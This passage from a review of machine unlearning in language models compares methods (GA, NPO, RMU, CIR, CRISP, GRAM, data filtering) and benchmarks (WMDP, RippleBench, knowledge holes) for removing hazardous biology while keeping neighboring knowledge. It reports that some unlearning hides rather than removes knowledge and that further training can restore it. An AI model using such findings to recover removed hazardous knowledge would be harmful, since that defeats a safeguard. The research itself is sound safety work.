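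The choice of neighbors for the retain set also matters. Chang and Lee compared retain sets made from their three groups, using two forms of retain loss. Training on structurally similar questions preserved that group better than the other retain sets did, by an average of 14.7 points with one loss and 7.35 with the other, but the benefit varied by unlearning method. With GA and the ordinary retain loss, the structurally similar group ended at 0.535, compared with 0.239 and 0.287 for the other retain sets. With NPO and the same loss, it ended at 0.374, compared with 0.409 and 0.371.

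### Giving the model better answers to learn

Dolgova and Stich attribute much of the damage to the false answers that unlearning trains the model to give on the forget set. Ideally, the model would instead learn the predictions of a model retrained without the forget set, but the developer does not have these. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates them by training a small teacher network on the retained examples closest to the forget set. The main network then learns the teacher's predictions for the forget set while continuing to train on the retain set.

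After half the couch pictures were deleted, this method differed from retraining by an average of 2.4 points across four measures, compared with 7.7 for GA. On couches alone, the average difference was 4.9 points, compared with 24.3 for GA. GA's accuracy on all retained pictures was 98.6 percent, close to the retrained network's 99.9 percent, but on the retained couches it was 66.6 percent, compared with the retrained network's 99.7 percent.

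The teacher had to learn from close examples. When Dolgova and Stich trained it on randomly chosen pictures instead, the unlearned network recognized only 20.0 percent of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4 percent for the retrained network. The whole procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining.

Nobody has shown that the method works for facts in a language model. The nearest comparison is another part of *What Should LLMs Forget*, which trains the model to spread its probability over many possible words instead of giving the fact. Models are similarly uncertain about invented facts they have never seen. This step improved forgetting by about 3.6 points but lowered the neighbor score by 2.3 points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other. Making the answer uncertain is therefore not enough to protect the neighbors, though a teacher trained on nearby facts might still do better.

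### Restricting what unlearning can change

Sondej and Yang try to remove the shared part of an update before applying it. In the France example, they used the fact about Rome to find the rows and columns of a weight matrix where the update would disturb facts about other capitals, and left those unchanged. This reduced the effect on the fact about Madrid from 33 to 5 percent of the effect on a paraphrase of the French fact.

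The full method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), does this without a control fact. It collects activations and gradients over the forget texts and finds their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Directions common to many texts probably carry general content, so CIR subtracts them and builds the update from what remains.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous facts from WMDP in Llama 3.1 8B, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on other hazardous facts. After this attack, the drop in accuracy on biology questions was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best earlier method. They also report 30 times less disruption, but that figure comes from stopping CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent and letting the earlier methods continue to 3 percent, because those achieved almost nothing under the stricter limit.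 Loss on general Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of harmless biology knowledge, so the evidence that CIR protects neighboring knowledge is much weaker than the evidence that its forgetting lasts.

The same experiments suggest a link between collateral damage and reversible forgetting. Across 50 runs, the attack usually reversed only the forgetting that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by more than 0.1 percent. Sondej and Yang's explanation is that training on related text easily repairs damaged general concepts, and the target facts return with them. If so, collateral damage is also a sign that the forgetting is superficial.

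Other methods try to find the weights that store the target and change only those. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three of them on TOFU, allowing each to change a tenth of the vectors thought to hold facts. On both language models they tried, changing a random tenth balanced forgetting and retention better than changing the tenth chosen by any of the three methods.

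The methods might have selected the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones. They first taught a model the retain set using all its weights, then taught it the forget set while changing only a random tenth of the vectors. Unlearning in that tenth worked no better than unlearning in a different random tenth, and none of the differences across four unlearning methods and two models was statistically significant.

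Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *LACUNA*. They trained the personal details of invented people into known weights of two OLMo models, using separate weights for the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained. They measured whether unlearning changed the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model, even though it suppressed them well. OracleGrad, which is given the correct weights and combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, scored 0.915. It had the best forgetting and retention of the methods tested, with little loss of utility. It also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training, though SimNPO resisted further training equally well for phone and driver's license numbers.

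The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their experiments differ. OracleGrad trains on retained examples, which Lee's group deliberately excluded. More importantly, the LACUNA models learned the retained people in weights that OracleGrad cannot change. In Lee's experiment, the tenth of the weights that stored the forget set had also helped to store the retain set, so changing only those weights could still damage retained facts. Boglioni and colleagues also compare OracleGrad with other methods rather than with the same method applied to random weights, so their results do not isolate the benefit of knowing where the facts are stored.

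Knowing where a fact is stored probably helps protect its neighbors if they are stored elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not have a clear location, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. In their test, the forget and retain questions always ask for different kinds of detail, such as email addresses and birth cities, because some unlearning methods removed facts poorly when both asked for the same kind. The test therefore leaves out neighbors of the same kind as the forgotten fact, which suffered most in Chang and Lee's experiment with real people.

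## Removing hazardous biology: what happens to the harmless biology beside it

Knowledge of virology can help one person develop a vaccine and another design a dangerous pathogen. A developer who removes it for safety will be removing knowledge closely related to facts that doctors, students and researchers need. Far more people have honest questions about viruses than plan to misuse the answers. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that should no longer help anyone make a virus more transmissible but should still explain how the immune system responds to an infection. Losing a celebrity's filmography is a nuisance, but losing basic immunology makes a model much less useful for medicine.

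### Why the usual check misses the damage

Most safety experiments use WMDP, the benchmark from Li and colleagues. Its biology part has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts wrote them to cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Experimenters use a low score as a proxy for ignorance of more dangerous material. The benchmark also supplies training text, with abstracts on expert-level virology as the forget set and abstracts on general biology as the retain set, though many experimenters use Wikipedia as the retain set.

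A method passes the usual check if the WMDP score falls toward 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, while MMLU stays about the same. RMU passes easily on Zephyr 7B. In the main comparison by Ling and colleagues, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 28.6 percent and MMLU only from 58.1 to 56.5. It did worse on the newer Qwen3 8B, where MMLU fell from 72.9 to 57.3. Researchers still rely on this check. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used the same two benchmarks to argue that a new method improves on RMU.

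As in RWKU, MMLU scores miss much of the damage near the target. When Ashuach and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on high-school and college biology questions fell by 9.1 points, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by 1.7. The biology questions come from general courses, so they are a poor measure of any damage to virology and immunology, which are closer to the material RMU targets.

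### Measuring the loss at each distance

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built *RippleBench*, a test that measures damage at increasing distances from the hazardous material. They had a language model assign a Wikipedia topic to each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. A search system then ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in content to each topic, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article. The benchmark has 352,961 questions about 70,706 articles.

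An article's distance from the target is its rank in this search. For influenza B, the first ten articles are about other influenza viruses, ranks 50 to 100 cover rhinovirus and similar viruses, and ranks 250 to 500 cover general subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Most articles beyond rank 500 are unrelated to influenza. When crowd workers compared two articles, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time if one was in the top ten and the other was distant, but only at chance level if both were distant. The ranks are therefore meaningful only as broad bands of distance.

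The ripple curve gives the average accuracy lost at each distance x:

R(x) = average over articles at distance x of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning).

If the original model answered 75 percent of the questions at distance 50 correctly and the unlearned model answered 69 percent, the curve's value there would be 6 percentage points. A good curve starts high at the target and falls to nearly zero for unrelated subjects. Rinberg and colleagues don't specify how quickly it should fall, because that depends on what knowledge a developer wants to keep.

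They tested eight methods on Llama 3 8B, using unlearned models that other researchers had released. With all eight, accuracy fell at distance 1 and generally recovered further out, though some loss remained beyond distance 50. The paper plots the curves and gives few exact values, but it describes clear differences.

| Method | What it does | Ripple curve |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set | More than 25 percent below the original model at distance 1, with large losses at every distance |
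| TAR | Trains the model to withstand later attempts to restore the knowledge | More than 25 percent below at distance 1, with large losses at every distance |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject | Smooth recovery with distance |
| RMU | Pushes activations on hazardous text in a random direction | General pattern of recovery, with losses that grew throughout training |
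| RMU+LAT | Adds training against attacks on the activations | Moderate loss at distance 1, less damage further out |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text to unrelated directions | Moderate loss at distance 1, near the original model at far distances |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations tied to the target | Moderate loss at distance 1, near the original model at far distances |
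| RepNoise | Makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise | General pattern of loss and recovery |

ELM's accuracy losses shrank smoothly as the questions moved away from the hazardous topics, roughly as they should with a selective method. TAR and GradDiff still lost accuracy on the questions furthest from those topics. Ling and colleagues also found that GradDiff did broad damage to Zephyr 7B, whose TruthfulQA score fell from 34.8 to 0.

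RR, PB&J and RMU+LAT caused little loss far from the target, but they also removed less near it. Methods that forgot more at distance 1 tended to lose more at distances 50 and 500. A small loss far away may therefore reflect weak forgetting, as it did with LoRA in RWKU. The loss also depends on when training stops. Across eight checkpoints saved during training, RMU's accuracy kept falling, whereas ELM's and GradDiff's fell and then partly recovered.

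Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and a compressed version of Yi 34B, and the RMU test on Zephyr. ELM's curves were nearly identical on all four models, which suggests their shape depends little on the model. The other six methods have results only for Llama.

The benchmark probably makes the curves flatter than they should be, because an article that is close to one hazardous topic and far from another counts at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. Some of the loss at distance 500 may therefore come from articles that are close to a different hazardous topic. Counting each article only at its smallest distance, an option the paper mentions, would show how much of the loss comes from this overlap.

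The answer key is also uneven, with B or C correct for 82 percent of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the curves, because the model answers the same questions before and after unlearning. But unlearning could change which letter a model defaults to when it can't answer. Without any knowledge of the subject, a model would score 10 percent by always answering A and 44 percent by always answering C.

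### Hazardous knowledge that remains

The unlearned models did far worse on the exact WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the nearest Wikipedia articles. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular examples more than the underlying subject. A single model could therefore lose harmless facts at distance 50 while keeping much of the hazardous knowledge it was supposed to forget.

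The gap is probably smaller than it first appears. The nearest article is sometimes about something unrelated, such as the album *Agent Orange* for the herbicide. The gap also shrinks substantially when the researchers measure distance by similarity of content instead of rank. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the WMDP questions are harder, since experts wrote them and a language model wrote the others from encyclopedia articles. Human reviewers found no decline in question quality with distance, but they did not test for this difference in difficulty. Encyclopedia facts about anthrax are also very different from knowledge of how to misuse it.

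*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study from November, also found that most of the unlearning methods it tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A WMDP score near 25 percent is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Knowledge holes

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage in written answers instead of multiple-choice scores. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr 7B released by Li and colleagues. To write questions near the target, they took five keywords from each of 200 documents in the biology forget set. After they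 removed invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, 105 remained.

An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 afterwards, and 45.7 percent of the answers received the lowest score, which usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply. None of the original model's answers had scored that low. The unlearned model could not, for example, coherently answer a harmless question about how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.4.

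The abstract gives a higher figure, up to 98.7 percent, from a different set of questions. Ko and colleagues trained a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail, with the highest reward for valid questions that produced gibberish. They kept only questions that earned this reward and filtered them down to 75 varied ones. The unlearned model received the lowest score on 74 of them. Because the questions were selected for failure, the figure shows that such failures exist and can be found, but it does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. The 45.7 percent figure is a better guide to the damage near the target, though its questions came from words in hazardous-biology papers and do not represent everyday use either.

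The questions from the search were similar in content to the other 105, which suggests that the knowledge holes RMU leaves are mostly near the knowledge it targets. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of such holes in models that also process images.

### Whether some of the loss is necessary

All of this assumes that losing neighboring knowledge is a fault. But Rinberg and colleagues cite Barez and colleagues (2025), who point out that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge. If so, a method that removed only the hazardous knowledge would leave the model able to rebuild the capability, and secure removal might require removing some harmless knowledge too.

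Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turn this idea into a procedure with an example from Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out if it knows that they have the same parents. Each chain of facts that supports the target is a path, and the path is only as strong as the fact the model is least sure of:

C(P) = the lowest confidence among the facts in path P.

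Deep unlearning requires both the model's confidence in the target and C(P) for every path to be at or below a chosen threshold. Weakening one fact on each path is enough. To choose which facts to remove, Wang's method finds a set that interrupts every path it has discovered and has the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up.

Suppose the model is 0.90 confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.80 that he is Ginny's, and 0.95 confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.70 that she is Ginny's. The cut with the lowest total confidence removes the two facts about Ginny's parents, for a total of 1.50, compared with 3.35 for removing all four. An ordinary locality test would count both removals as collateral damage, although both help prevent the model from inferring the target fact. In experiments on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, Wang and colleagues found that the models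 could still infer the target when only the target was removed. Their cuts produced deeper forgetting and avoided much of the harm from removing supporting knowledge without limit.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to biology. A dangerous capability may have many more supporting paths than a family relationship, so even the smallest cut could remove a lot of ordinary virology. The model's confidence is also a poor measure of a fact's value, since a vaccine researcher may need a fact in which the model has low confidence.

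More importantly, the argument only justifies removing facts that could provide a route to a weapon, and most of the measured damage does not fit that description. A model that produces gibberish when asked how virology relates to medicine has not closed off such a route, nor has one that forgets chlorophyll because the prompt mentions biosecurity. None of the eight methods in RippleBench selects what to remove by tracing how the model could infer the target.

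A repair experiment by Ko and colleagues also suggests that much of the loss is unnecessary. They made Mistral 7B unlearn harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, using gradient ascent combined with mismatched answers and a retain loss. The average score on neighboring questions fell from 7.3 to 3.5. Ordinary training on the questions it had become worse at answering raised the score to 7.5, while the share of harmful answers rose from 0 to 10 percent. This shows that the model can answer these questions well while giving relatively few harmful answers. It does not show that the old knowledge came back, because the model had trained on the questions used to test it.

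Another repair method, which pulled the model's predictions back toward those of the original model, restored the neighboring answers almost as well but brought harmful answers back in 90 percent of cases. New searches found more holes after both repairs. Neighboring and harmful knowledge may be partly entangled, but that would justify far less damage than these experiments found.

### What newer unlearning methods cost the neighbors

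Ashuach and colleagues designed CRISP to separate hazardous from harmless features before removing anything. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features, each ideally corresponding to a recognizable concept. They select the features much more active on hazardous virology text than on general biology text. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA to suppress those features on the hazardous text while keeping activations on the general text close to the original.

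They compared CRISP with RMU and ELM after trying 200 settings for each method. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, and its last column shows how many biology points the model lost for each point of forgetting.

| Method | WMDP biology | General biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) | Biology lost per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 | |
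| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

CRISP caused the most forgetting and the smallest loss of general biology. On Gemma 2 2B, it lost 0.8 points of biology against 6.5 for RMU, with only slightly less forgetting. If WMDP scores are a fair measure of forgetting, this is the best evidence so far that most of RMU's damage is avoidable. ELM did twice as much damage per point of forgetting as RMU on Llama, so its smooth ripple curve does not mean its losses are small.

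The fluency scores, an AI judge's ratings of text about general and hazardous topics, show damage that multiple-choice questions don't detect. When the prompt began "Viral replication requires host cells", the RMU model continued with a jumble of short words, and the ELM model wrote "blah blah blah" and refused to discuss the subject. The CRISP model wrote a coherent continuation, but its average fluency score was still 38 percent below the original model's.

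RA², the method from Ling and colleagues, replaces RMU's random direction with a pull toward nearby activations that the model produces on ordinary text. Reversing only that pull in Zephyr cut accuracy from 43.0 to 24.0 percent on MMLU questions that followed a hazardous example. The usual check would not have shown this difference, because the WMDP biology score stayed at about 29 percent and MMLU at about 57.

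The original Qwen3 8B scored 73.0 percent on these combined prompts, compared with 50.6 percent after RA² and 44.5 percent after RMU. Both losses are large, though RA²'s is smaller. These prompts place ordinary academic questions beside hazardous text, so they do not measure how much virology or immunology the model keeps.

### Filtering the training data and removable modules

A developer can also keep a model from learning hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained several terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary. These models scored much lower on the WMDP questions and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

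O'Brien's team observed no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology, but this leaves open whether ability in neighboring biology declined. The filters do remove harmless text, because the researchers chose to discard too much rather than too little. In the last stage of training, the word list alone removed 9.4 percent of the documents. When a trained classifier was used to check the flagged documents, the share removed fell to 5.0 percent. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of what the list had removed as acceptable.

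Filtering also produces a single model with fixed knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a more flexible approach called GRAM, developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons, or modules, to every layer of the model. Ordinary text trains the model as usual, but virology text changes only the virology module because the general weights are frozen. The developer can later delete the module or keep it for trusted users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

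In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a GRAM module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, with no loss of general performance. The tests measured how well the models predicted text and did not include practical tasks. GRAM does little to protect harmless virology, because the module learns from virology text as a whole and deleting it removes the useful parts too. Its advantage is that a vetted biosecurity laboratory can keep the module while other users receive a model without it.

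None of Anthropic's production models uses GRAM. Anthropic says that it and other AI companies currently limit access by training models to refuse harmful requests and by screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and it does not list unlearning among its safeguards. The current safeguards can also affect harmless uses, since the company says they are hard to make robust without worsening performance on harmless requests. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them cleanly.
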